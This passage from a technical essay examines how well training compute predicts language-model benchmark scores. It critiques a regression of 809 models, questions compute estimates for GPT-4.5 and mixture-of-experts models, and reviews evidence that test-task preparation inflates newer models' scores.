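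The drop occurs because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and three wrong answers 0.2 each, so it picks the correct one. If one wrong answer instead has 0.6 and the others have zero, the model gets the question wrong, even though the correct answer still has 0.4. Predicting accuracy therefore requires knowing how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these tend to rise along with the probability of the correct answer, but they can differ by several orders of magnitude among questions where the correct answer has the same probability. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel the effect, because a shift between two wrong answers matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct one.

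Researchers at Apple replied that benchmark scores are predictable after all if the analyst skips the loss and fits the scores directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

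where $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled for guessing on multiple-choice tests. On twelve benchmarks, the average error for held-out models was 2.0 percentage points. It ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. They argue that going from compute to loss and then from loss to accuracy compounds the errors of two fits.

The two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues predicted the performance of models with at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, and they left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing. Their equation works well once scores on a benchmark have started to improve with scale. On many of the irregular tasks in the older data, the models are too weak to have reached that point, or the scores change direction in ways that a steadily rising curve can't reproduce.

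van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, looked at a harder case. They used Delphi, a set of models trained with the same recipe at twelve compute budgets, the largest of which was 10²³ FLOP. That model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A standard fit to models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP missed this score by 13 points, and including models with up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12. Most of the smaller models had scored close to zero, so their scores contained almost no information about the slope.

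Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models hints, either by showing them part of a worked solution or by combining their next-token predictions with those of another model that had seen the solution. More help raised scores in much the same way as more compute did, so the researchers could fit both together and then set the amount of help to zero to estimate scores without hints. With the second kind of hint, the fit to models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP came within 3 points of the actual score. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. The main comparisons were deliberately difficult, with some models scoring zero and others scoring above it. The results suggest that some of the apparent unpredictability of benchmark scores comes from tests that can't measure small differences among weak models. However, the method requires a reference solution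 for every problem, which limits where it can be used.

### Crossing seven recipes with seven corpora

All these experiments vary the amount of compute or data. An experiment published in September 2026 was designed to measure the separate contributions of better model recipes and better text since 2019. It used one openly published model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's and included changes to the architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The corpora ran from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that software had filtered for quality.

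The experimenters trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and used held-out loss to find the best model size at each budget. They couldn't use loss to compare corpora, because models with equal loss have similar capabilities only if they were trained on the same data (Lourie et al., 2026). Instead, they compared OLMES scores, which combine ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

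Differences in score were converted into compute factors by finding the smallest compute budget at which an improved model matched the reference model's score. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and changing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

They also trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted the scores with

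$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{recipe effect} + \text{corpus effect} + \text{residual}$$

This gave an R² of 0.88. The experimenters concluded that gains from recipes and from data are mostly independent. A full grid has an advantage over a collection of released models because every recipe appears once with every corpus, so the two are uncorrelated and their shares of R² don't overlap.

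The 0.88 is somewhat inflated, however, because the fit uses 13 parameters (one average, six recipe effects and six corpus effects) for 49 scores. Adjusted R² is about 0.84. The 12% of the variance that the fit leaves unexplained includes both interactions between recipe and corpus and chance differences between runs. The grid had only one run per combination, so the scores can't separate the two. Repeating some combinations with other random starting values would have shown how much of the 12% was noise.

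A high R² is also compatible with a large interaction between the newest recipe and the newest corpus, the combination that matters most for the question of independence, because R² averages over the whole grid. In a seven-by-seven grid, a single combination could depart from the additive pattern by 2.8 standard deviations of the scores, and R² would still be 0.88 if all the others fitted the pattern perfectly.

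The compute factors are a more direct test. If the gains were independent when measured in compute, their product should equal the gain from making both changes.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Factor per year | Factor over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe alone | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Corpus alone | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Product of the two | 1.87 | 44 |
| Both changed together | 1.57 | 15 |

The measured joint gain is a factor of about 15, roughly a third of the 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate gains and only slightly larger than the gain from data alone. The reported range for the joint annual factor is 1.49 to 1.65, or about 11 to 20 over six years. If this range and those for the separate factors each extend one standard deviation either way, and the errors are independent, the gap between 15 and 44 is about 2.3 standard deviations. Chance could explain some of the gap, but the figures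 don't support multiplying the two gains.

Additive scores and a joint factor far below the product can both be right. An effect of $\delta$ points is worth a factor of $10^{\delta/b}$ only if the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope $b$ for every recipe and corpus. In that case, adding two effects multiplies their factors:

$$10^{(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/b} = 10^{\delta_1/b} \times 10^{\delta_2/b}$$

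If the line bends, this no longer holds. In the invented example below, a new recipe adds 2 points at every budget and a new corpus adds 6, so their effects on the score are additive.

| Share of full budget | Old recipe and corpus | New recipe | New corpus | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 42 | 46 | 48 |
| 1/4 | 38 | 40 | 44 | 46 |
| 1/12 | 34 | 36 | 40 | 42 |
| 1/15 | 32 | 34 | 38 | 40 |

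The old recipe and corpus score 40 with the full compute budget. The new recipe reaches that score with a quarter of the budget, the new corpus with a twelfth, and both together with a fifteenth. Multiplying the separate savings would give a factor of 48, but the combined saving is only a factor of 15, because the score rises faster with compute at small budgets and the last few points of improvement save little compute.

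Curvature is only one possible explanation for the real gap. The slopes may differ between recipes, or better data may fix some of the same weaknesses as a better recipe. Tuning is another concern, because the experimenters concentrated on the peak learning rate and took OLMo 2's from settings its developers had published for small models. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough for a model with about 290 million parameters, so most of the runs fall in the range where tuning matters most. The experimenters expect the uncertainty in the recipe gains to exceed their error bars. The Pile, an 825-gigabyte corpus that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES mostly tests ordinary English. A coding benchmark could have ranked the corpora differently.

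### Frontier scale and reinforcement learning

The experiment's largest budget was 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training a state-of-the-art model often takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Li and colleagues, which is over a million times as much. At that scale, the relative sizes of the gains from data and from recipes could easily reverse. Several of the newer recipe changes keep training stable in very large models or reduce the compute needed for long inputs. They add little to a small model with inputs of 2,048 tokens, but without them a developer might not be able to use a frontier budget at all. A compute factor measured at a small budget does not include that benefit.

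The value of careful data selection, by contrast, could shrink as models grow. A small model can absorb only a limited amount of text, so careful selection helps it a great deal. A frontier model needs far more text, and strict filtering might mean training it on the same pages many times. The experiment didn't cover text generated by other models or new material from human experts, both of which could add to the supply of good text.

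The grid, Farseer and the Hoffmann runs also cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The experimenters behind the grid believe that much of the progress of the past two years came from this stage. Hinted scaling laws do cover some models with further training, but they relate scores to the number of parameters and don't vary the compute spent on that training. Measuring the contribution of reinforcement learning would require an experiment that starts from the same pretrained model each time and changes only the amount or kind of reinforcement learning.

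## Regressions across released models

Controlled experiments use far less compute than frontier models, so most of the evidence about frontier scale comes from models that companies trained for their own purposes. Researchers collect scores and compute figures for as many of these models as they can, then fit one equation to all of them. This covers a far wider range of compute than one research team could pay for, but the researchers can't control the training recipes, and they have to guess the compute for many proprietary models.

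### The 809 models

The February 2026 regression by Mertens and colleagues uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question. They rescaled the scores so that guessing earns zero, then converted them to log-odds. Most scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face tested openly downloadable models under uniform conditions. The leaderboard had no proprietary models, so they added results from TIGER Lab, which created the test. Developers reported some of those scores for their own models. Mertens and colleagues collected many of the training-token counts by hand from release papers and developers' pages.

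The sample runs from October 2022 to March 2025, split into three release periods starting in October 2022, October 2023 and July 2024. It leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because the data don't include the compute spent on answering. Each of the ten main developers has its own fixed effect. Seven qualified by having more than three models in the data and at least one with a rescaled score above 30%. Mertens and colleagues added OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because their models are well known and strong. Picking developers partly for a high score makes their effects look somewhat larger relative to those of other developers.

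All other developers, who account for 687 of the 809 models, share one constant. Differences in skill among them are therefore part of the residual, not the developer share.

Mertens and colleagues ran the regression on all models, on those from the ten main developers, and separately on the higher-compute and lower-compute halves of the main developers' models. The last column of the table shows the effect of the latest release period, relative to the earliest, as a compute factor.

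| Sample | Models | Slope per tenfold compute | R² | Shared gain over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 0.526 | 7.5× |
| Main developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.637 | 2.2× |
| Main developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.10 | 0.683 | 1.7× |
| Main developers, larger half | 61 | 0.47 | 0.614 | 51× |

In the full sample, the Shapley decomposition attributes 32% of the variance to compute and 21% to release period and developer together, leaving a residual of 47%. Among the main developers, the residual falls to 36%. Part of that drop probably comes from excluding hundreds of fine-tuned models released by small developers, though R² also depends on how widely compute varies in each sample.

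### Developer effects and the shared gain

Mertens and colleagues report the largest developer effects for Nvidia and Microsoft, about 1.41 log-odds above the small developers. At the slope of 0.79, a small developer would need about 61 times as much compute to match an Nvidia or Microsoft model.

The estimated effects are much less certain for the companies that most people have in mind when they ask about secret techniques. OpenAI's effect is 0.81 log-odds with a standard error of 0.69. This corresponds to a compute factor of about 10, with a range of 1.4 to 79 within one standard error. Anthropic and xAI have similar margins of error. These companies released only large models in the period, so the regression estimates their effects by extending a line whose slope comes mostly from smaller models. If the true slope is shallower for large models, the line overpredicts their performance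 and the regression underestimates the companies' advantage.

Models from the main developers also differ widely after accounting for developer effects. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentile residuals is equivalent to a 41-fold difference in compute. For comparison, OpenAI's estimated advantage over Meta in the full sample is equivalent to only a 2.2-fold difference.

The shared gain of 7.5 over the whole period is oddly distributed over time. The effect is 0.70 log-odds for the middle period and 0.69 for the last, so the regression places all of the gain before July 2024. Among the main developers alone, the gain from the first period to the last is 0.31 log-odds with a standard error of 0.23, which is compatible with no gain. These results make 7.5 a poor figure to quote as the general rate of algorithmic progress.

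*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares such estimates to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that increases in capital and labour don't account for. The estimates include the effect of anything that raised scores over time without adding to recorded compute. The paper also objects to treating better methods as a single multiplier for models of all sizes, because Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had mostly benefited large training runs.

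The estimates in the table point in the same direction, with a factor of 1.7 for the smaller half and 51 for the larger. The underlying effects are 0.26 and 0.80 log-odds. Much of the contrast between the factors comes from the conversion, which divides the larger half's effect by a slope of only 0.47.

Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the slope changed from one period to the next. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the increase of 0.16 has a standard error of 0.19. They correctly report no statistically significant change, but the 95% interval for the increase runs from about −0.22 to +0.54, so the slope could have nearly doubled without the test detecting it.

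### Where the 80–90% comes from

The abstract attributes 80–90% of "performance differences" at the frontier to compute, and MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short announcement of the study, gives the same range for performance "explained by scale alone". To get this range, Mertens and colleagues added up the fitted terms for compute, release period and developer plus the residual for each top-scoring model, and took compute's share of the sum. The result is not a share of variance, although both phrases sound like one. The announcement's phrase is especially easy to misread because the sentence before it mentions the Shapley decomposition, which is a different calculation.

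The published coefficients are enough to repeat this for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model in the sample, with a recorded compute of $10^{27.6}$ FLOP:

- The compute term is 0.789 × 27.6, or 21.8.
- The release period adds 0.7 and the developer 0.8.
- The residual is −0.5, because the fit predicts 2.2 log-odds and the model scored 1.7.

Compute's share is 21.8 out of 22.8, or 95%. But this counts compute from 1 FLOP, and no language model was trained with so little. Counting from $10^{18}$ FLOP subtracts 18 × 0.789 from the compute term and lowers the share to 88%. Counting from $10^{23}$ FLOP, about the training compute of a good open model in 2022, lowers it to 78%. No starting point is correct, so a figure of 80–90% can't be right or wrong in the way an R² can.

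Splitting the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 into components avoids this problem because the starting point cancels. Compute contributed +2.9 log-odds to a rise of about 2.5, and the residual contributed −1.3.

Most of the −1.3 comes from the starting model, Llama 2 70B, which scored 0.9 log-odds above its prediction. GPT-4.5's weak performance for its size accounts for less, since it scored 0.5 below its prediction. With a more typical starting model, the residual would have offset less of the compute term, and the rise would have been larger.

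### A shallower slope among large models

The +2.9 is calculated from the slope for all 809 models, most of which are far smaller than the two being compared. In the larger half of the main developers' models, ten times the compute added only 0.47 log-odds. That slope differs from the smaller half's by about 2.4 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. The standard errors are rough, because they are clustered by developer and tend to be too small with so few developers, at most ten in each half. Even so, the larger half's slope is better suited to a claim about the frontier.

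Applying its coefficients to the same two models changes the balance:

| Component | Coefficients from all models | Coefficients from the larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Release period | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Residual | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Compute is still the largest component, at about two-thirds of the rise. But release period and developer together now add 1.5, close to compute's 1.7. Previously, they added about a third as much as compute. OpenAI's advantage over Meta also grows from 0.3 to 0.7 log-odds, as expected if the steeper slope had included the effect of OpenAI's techniques in the effect of its compute.

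A shallower slope at the top could mean that added compute improves scores less there, at least on this test. It could also come from errors in the compute figures, which are largest for these models.

### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues took their figures for leading proprietary models from LifeArchitect.AI, whose *Models Table* lists parameter and token counts for hundreds of models. They acknowledge that these figures are estimates, but use them because they would otherwise have to leave out the leading models. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is $10^{27.6}$ FLOP, or about 4.0 × 10²⁷.

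Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, lower by a factor of 62. Epoch inferred this figure from the model's benchmark scores. It fitted curves of score against compute to models with known compute, then found the compute that matched GPT-4.5's results. In tests on models with known compute, the method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An estimate made this way can't be used to explain scores, because a model whose compute is inferred from its scores will fall near the fitted line whatever its true compute was.

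Hardware gives a better check. Epoch AI has more evidence about GPT-4.5's computer cluster than about its FLOP, and estimates between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for between 90 and 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Both high figures together give

$$100{,}000 \times 165 \times 86{,}400 \times 10^{15} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{27} \text{ FLOP}$$

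if every chip runs at full speed without a pause. That is about a third of the figure in the regression. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, still wouldn't reach it. Large training runs achieve well under the peak in practice, and at an assumed 40% the two ends of the range are 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, with an estimated training compute of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The regression uses 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, from the same month, which is almost nine times the estimate for Grok-3. The GPT-4.5 figure is very probably too high by a factor of 7 to 30.

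The next table shows how this affects the compute term in the comparison with Llama 2 70B, whose compute is well known.

| GPT-4.5's training compute | Basis | Compute term at slope 0.79 | Compute term at slope 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27.6 | Figure in the regression | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 10^26.8 | Hardware, high end | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 10^26.1 | Hardware, low end | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 10^25.8 | Epoch AI, from benchmark scores | 1.5 | 0.9 |

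With the original slope and the hardware estimates, compute accounts for 1.7 to 2.3 of the 2.5 log-odds, or roughly 70% to 90%. The overlap with the published range is a coincidence, because the two ranges measure different quantities. The correction also shrinks the fall in the residual from 1.3 to between 0.2 and 0.7, which removes much of the puzzle about it.

The numbers in the last column are probably too low. If the recorded figures overstate compute most for the largest models, they shift the top of the line to the right and make it look flatter than it is. Part of the 0.47 would then come from the same error that the lower rows correct, and applying both corrections in full would count that error twice. Finding out how far the slope rises would require a refit with better compute figures.

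Random errors flatten a slope too, even when they are as likely to be too high as too low. Epoch AI labels its compute records as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Suppose that "within a factor of 10" covers 90% of cases, which means a standard deviation of about 0.6 in $\log_{10} C$, and that true compute in a group of models has a standard deviation of 0.8. The fitted slope is then the true one multiplied by

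$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.6^2} = 0.64$$

so a true slope of 0.79 would come out at about 0.51. That applies to a group in which every figure is an estimate. Mertens and colleagues took estimated parameter and token counts for 49 models from LifeArchitect.AI. If all 49 are in the larger half and the other 12 figures there are exact, the average error is smaller and the slope would fall to about 0.54. Random error in those estimates could therefore explain most of a drop from 0.79 to 0.47, though less of it if some of the 49 are elsewhere in the sample.

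### Parameters that a model doesn't use

Some of the compute figures also count operations that never took place. The formula 6ND assumes that every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so most parameters are not used for any given token, and N should be the number of active parameters.

DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With all the parameters, 6ND gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $10^{25.8}$, the value that Mertens and colleagues record. With only the active parameters, it gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, or $10^{24.5}$. V3's absence from Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP is consistent with the lower value. Epoch also puts the earlier DeepSeek-V2 at 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches that model's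 21 billion active parameters and not its total of 236 billion.

Overstating a DeepSeek model's compute by a factor of 18 raises its predicted score by about 1 log-odds. This makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was, which lowers the model's residual or DeepSeek's developer effect. That developer effect is the smallest of the ten in the full sample, which is surprising for a company known for training strong models cheaply. Overstated compute would lower it, but how much depends on how many DeepSeek models are in the data and how their compute was counted.

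### Compute spent on another model

Some models appear to need little training compute because much of the computation went into training another model. To illustrate progress below the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compare the smallest models that reach a rescaled score of 15%. The first is Google's Flan-UL2, which scored 16.6% with $10^{23.1}$ FLOP, and the later one is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which scored 18.0% with $10^{21.4}$ FLOP. Training compute fell by a factor of 50 without lowering the score. In log-odds, the reduction in compute lowers the score by 1.4, while shared progress adds 0.7 and the difference between the two developers adds 0.8.

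Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing the less useful parts of a finished 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the rest on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. The recorded $10^{21.4}$ FLOP covers only this retraining, since about 4.2 billion parameters and 94 billion tokens give 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Nvidia trained the original model on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Including that, Minitron took about six times as much compute as Flan-UL2, so the 50-fold saving in compute disappears.

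The appropriate number depends on the purpose. A company that already owns the large model can make the small one with 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, while someone starting with nothing also needs the compute to train the large model. A user of the small model runs 4 billion parameters either way. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the same question about small models trained on text generated by a larger model, but does not answer it.

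Microsoft's Phi models rely heavily on text of that kind. So the two developers with the largest estimated advantage, Nvidia and Microsoft, both released small models that borrowed from larger ones. The factor of 61 may still reflect real skill, because any competitor could have tried the same methods, but it shouldn't be read as the saving in total compute. The same applies to the largest efficiency gain that Mertens and colleagues report, an up to 8,000-fold reduction in the compute needed to reach modest scores.

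### What the robustness checks cover

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with quarters in place of the three release periods, and then with a smooth curve over months. These checks address the concern that a developer releasing most of its models late in a period would get credit for progress that everyone had made. The variance shares and developer effects stayed about the same.

They also tried two asymmetric alternatives to the log-odds scale. These are roughly equivalent to raising the scores to the power of 0.7 or 1.2 before taking log-odds. With those powers, the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 is about 2.4 or 2.7, instead of 2.5, so it isn't surprising that the frontier result still holds.

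A further check uses MATH Level 5, a hard mathematics test, instead of MMLU-Pro for 785 models. Compute is again the main source of frontier gains, which is some evidence that the results don't just reflect the quirks of one test. The comparison between open and proprietary models is less clean on this test, because many of the proprietary scores come from prompts without worked examples, while the leaderboard scores come from prompts with four.

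All these versions use the same compute figures, so none of them can reveal that GPT-4.5's figure is too high or that V3's counts idle parameters. Leaving out every model with estimated compute would protect the slope from errors in those estimates, but it would also remove GPT-4.5 and most of its rivals, leaving little data on the proprietary frontier. A more useful test would keep these models and rerun the regression many times, drawing each model's compute from a plausible range. This would give the frontier share an interval that includes the uncertainty about compute.

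### Other regressions and newer models

Zhang and colleagues provide a partial cross-check using the same leaderboard and about 2,400 more open models, released up to March 2026, that they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted their 98% curve to one release period at a time and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it. On MMLU-Pro and three other benchmarks, that share stayed within 2 percentage points of 98% from mid-2024 to March 2025. On MATH Level 5, more than the expected 2% of newer models scored above the curve, so attainable scores had risen at the same compute.

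The stable result for MMLU-Pro agrees with the release-period effects of 0.70 and 0.69, which also show no shared gain after mid-2024. The two groups used many of the same models, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Still, it suggests that the 7.5-fold figure would have differed with another benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their curve with a flat line that ignores compute. They scored both with a loss that penalizes a model above the line 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which suits a 98% boundary. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the curve's loss on the next period's models was 21% lower than the flat line's, so knowing a model's compute removes about a fifth of the error in locating the upper edge. As with the 32% share of variance, factors other than compute account for most of the spread, though the two percentages aren't directly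 comparable.

MMLU-Pro scores depend heavily on pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found that base models, without further training, already scored close to the upper edge on MMLU-Pro. On MATH Level 5 and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, base models scored well below the edge, and later training made up the difference. Nearly all training compute goes to pretraining, so a regression of MMLU-Pro scores on training compute is close to a best case for how much variation compute can explain.

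According to Epoch AI, most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on later stages of training. From about September 2024, new ways of training models to reason made those later stages much more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods can cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance by a factor of ten, though the figure varies by benchmark. At a slope of 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, that reduction is equivalent to a gain of 0.79 log-odds, which is more than the whole shared gain that Mertens and colleagues measured.

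Epoch thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, yet did better on many tasks, including coding and search. If we divided the rise between those two models as we did the rise from Llama 2, compute's contribution would be negative. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Tripling compute adds less than 0.4 log-odds at the slope for all models, enough to raise a score from 50% to 59%.

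Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. Adding them back didn't change the variance shares, as expected with ten models among more than 800. Frontier progress depended less on scale in that analysis, though compute was still the largest contributor. A regression on models from 2025 and 2026 could give a very different split, but it would need separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute spent on each answer.

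## What the unexplained part contains

The regression by Mertens and colleagues leaves 47% of the variance in scores unexplained, and among the main developers' models the residuals span the equivalent of a 41-fold difference in compute. A residual is the actual score minus the predicted score, so it reflects every influence on the score that the equation omits. These influences can include secret techniques and luck, but some have little to do with a model's capability.

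If these influences are independent of one another, their variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{residual}} = \sigma^2_{\text{design}} + \sigma^2_{\text{preparation}} + \sigma^2_{\text{omitted compute}} + \sigma^2_{\text{set-up}} + \sigma^2_{\text{specialisation}} + \sigma^2_{\text{chance}}$$

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so removing even a large influence can leave considerable scatter. For example, if the residual has a standard deviation of 0.5 log-odds and one influence has a standard deviation of 0.4, recording that influence would explain 64% of the residual variance but would only reduce the standard deviation to 0.3.

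The influences overlap. For example, a developer that selects its training text carefully probably also includes more exam-style questions. The measurements below also come from different sets of models, so they can't be added up to reach 47%.

### Design and data choices

Two models with the same numbers of parameters and training tokens can still differ in training data and architecture. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded such differences for 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, including architectural details and the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text in the training data. Many developers don't publish those shares, so Liu and colleagues also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and used another model to sort the texts by type. When they checked this method against three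 public corpora, the correlation between a type's share of a model's output and its share of the training data was 0.92 for web text but only 0.37 for books.

For each benchmark, they trained one predictor on parameters and tokens alone and another on those plus the additional features. Both predictors combined many small decision trees. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, on models outside the training sample. The second column shows the error from always guessing the median score.

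| Benchmark | Median guess | Parameters and tokens | All features | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (predicting a missing word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 17% |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |

Adding design and data features reduced the average prediction error on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28%. If the distribution of errors keeps the same shape, squared error falls by about 6% to 48%. By this rough conversion, the features explain that share of the variation that scale leaves unexplained. The upper figure may be too high, because Liu and colleagues chose the features by how much each one reduced the prediction error.

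They also fitted a power law in parameters and tokens to each benchmark. R² ranged from 0.85 on GSM8K to 0.29 on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA scores hardly vary between models, so its R² is low even though its prediction error is the smallest of any test scored by accuracy.

The share of code in the training data was one of the most useful features, but its effect depended on the test. Models with more than about 20–25% code did better at programming and worse on tests of everyday language. A single constant for data quality can't represent both effects. Liu and colleagues trained several 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures and mostly found the same pattern. Architecture mattered less. Three common choices each made a difference of only about 1.5 to 3.4 points after a correction for the tendency of noisy estimates to look large.

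Apart from those small training runs, the evidence is observational. The architectures and data mixtures that developers favor change over time, so a feature may improve the prediction partly because it correlates with release date.

### Preparation for the test

Some of the features that helped Liu and colleagues predict scores may reflect how much a model trained on material resembling the test. Models such as Microsoft's Phi, which trained on artificial text, use many question words in their unprompted output, probably because their training data included questions and answers. Models that used more question words tended to score higher on ARC Challenge.

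*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines training on the test task, which doesn't require leaked test questions. A developer may add exam-style questions to the training data, or choose among data mixtures by their benchmark scores.

They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, roughly when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. Their equation was

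$$A = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta \times \text{new} + \text{residual}$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the guessing rate, $c_e$ is the point on the log-compute scale where scores start to rise, and "new" is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is therefore the lead of newer models at equal compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

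Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The lead fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero.

Fine-tuning might have hidden a real advantage, so the researchers also tried to produce the lead artificially. They fine-tuned only the older models, which then scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 higher on GSM8K than untouched copies, close to the lead of the newer models. In another experiment they changed only the form of the questions. Evaluators usually score ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by checking which answer text the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it the options. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When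 the researchers listed the options and had the model pick one, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU, removing the list of options cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. If newer models had memorised the test questions, they should have had an advantage in both formats.

Equal preparation also made compute a better predictor. Among the older models, a straight-line fit of MMLU accuracy on log-compute had an R² of 0.63 before fine-tuning and 0.95 after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. Unequal preparation doesn't explain the whole increase, because many of the weaker models scored at the guessing level before fine-tuning, where extra compute doesn't raise the score and a straight line fits badly. The equation above, which allows for a flat start and for the newer models' lead, already had an R² of 0.94 across all 56 models before fine-tuning, and 0.99 afterwards.

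In a regression like that of Mertens and colleagues, the residual contains only the differences in preparation that the release-period and developer effects don't capture. Practices that all developers adopt at about the same time raise the release-period effect, and one company's habits raise its developer effect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same problem on MMLU-Pro, the test used in that regression, so better preparation may account for part of the 7.5-fold shared gain.

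In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with variants that different groups had fine-tuned for mathematics. The variants averaged 27 points higher than the base model on reasoning tests. Wang and Heckel then gave all the models a short round of reinforcement learning, first on one problem with a known answer and then on the test questions, using each model's own most frequent answer as the target. The gap almost disappeared, except for models that had been trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

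One paper concludes that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But its alignment step is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so the result could also mean that a good base model needs very little of this training to reason well.

There is also no single way to prepare all models equally. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16% depending on the collection. According to *No Second Run* (2026), scores also rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data, and the slope differs between base models. A model that starts behind can therefore overtake another after more fine-tuning, so the ranking depends on how much data the evaluator uses.

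### Compute that the records omit

Training compute calculated as 6ND leaves out reinforcement learning and the computation that a reasoning model uses for each answer. An article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind illustrates how much this can matter by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that probably started from GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. Epoch thinks the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that figure or the shared base model.

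A scaling model would miss nearly all of this gain. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so after rescaling for guessing, the two scores are −0.82 and +0.82 log-odds, a rise of 1.6. At the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues estimated, 10% more compute predicts a rise of

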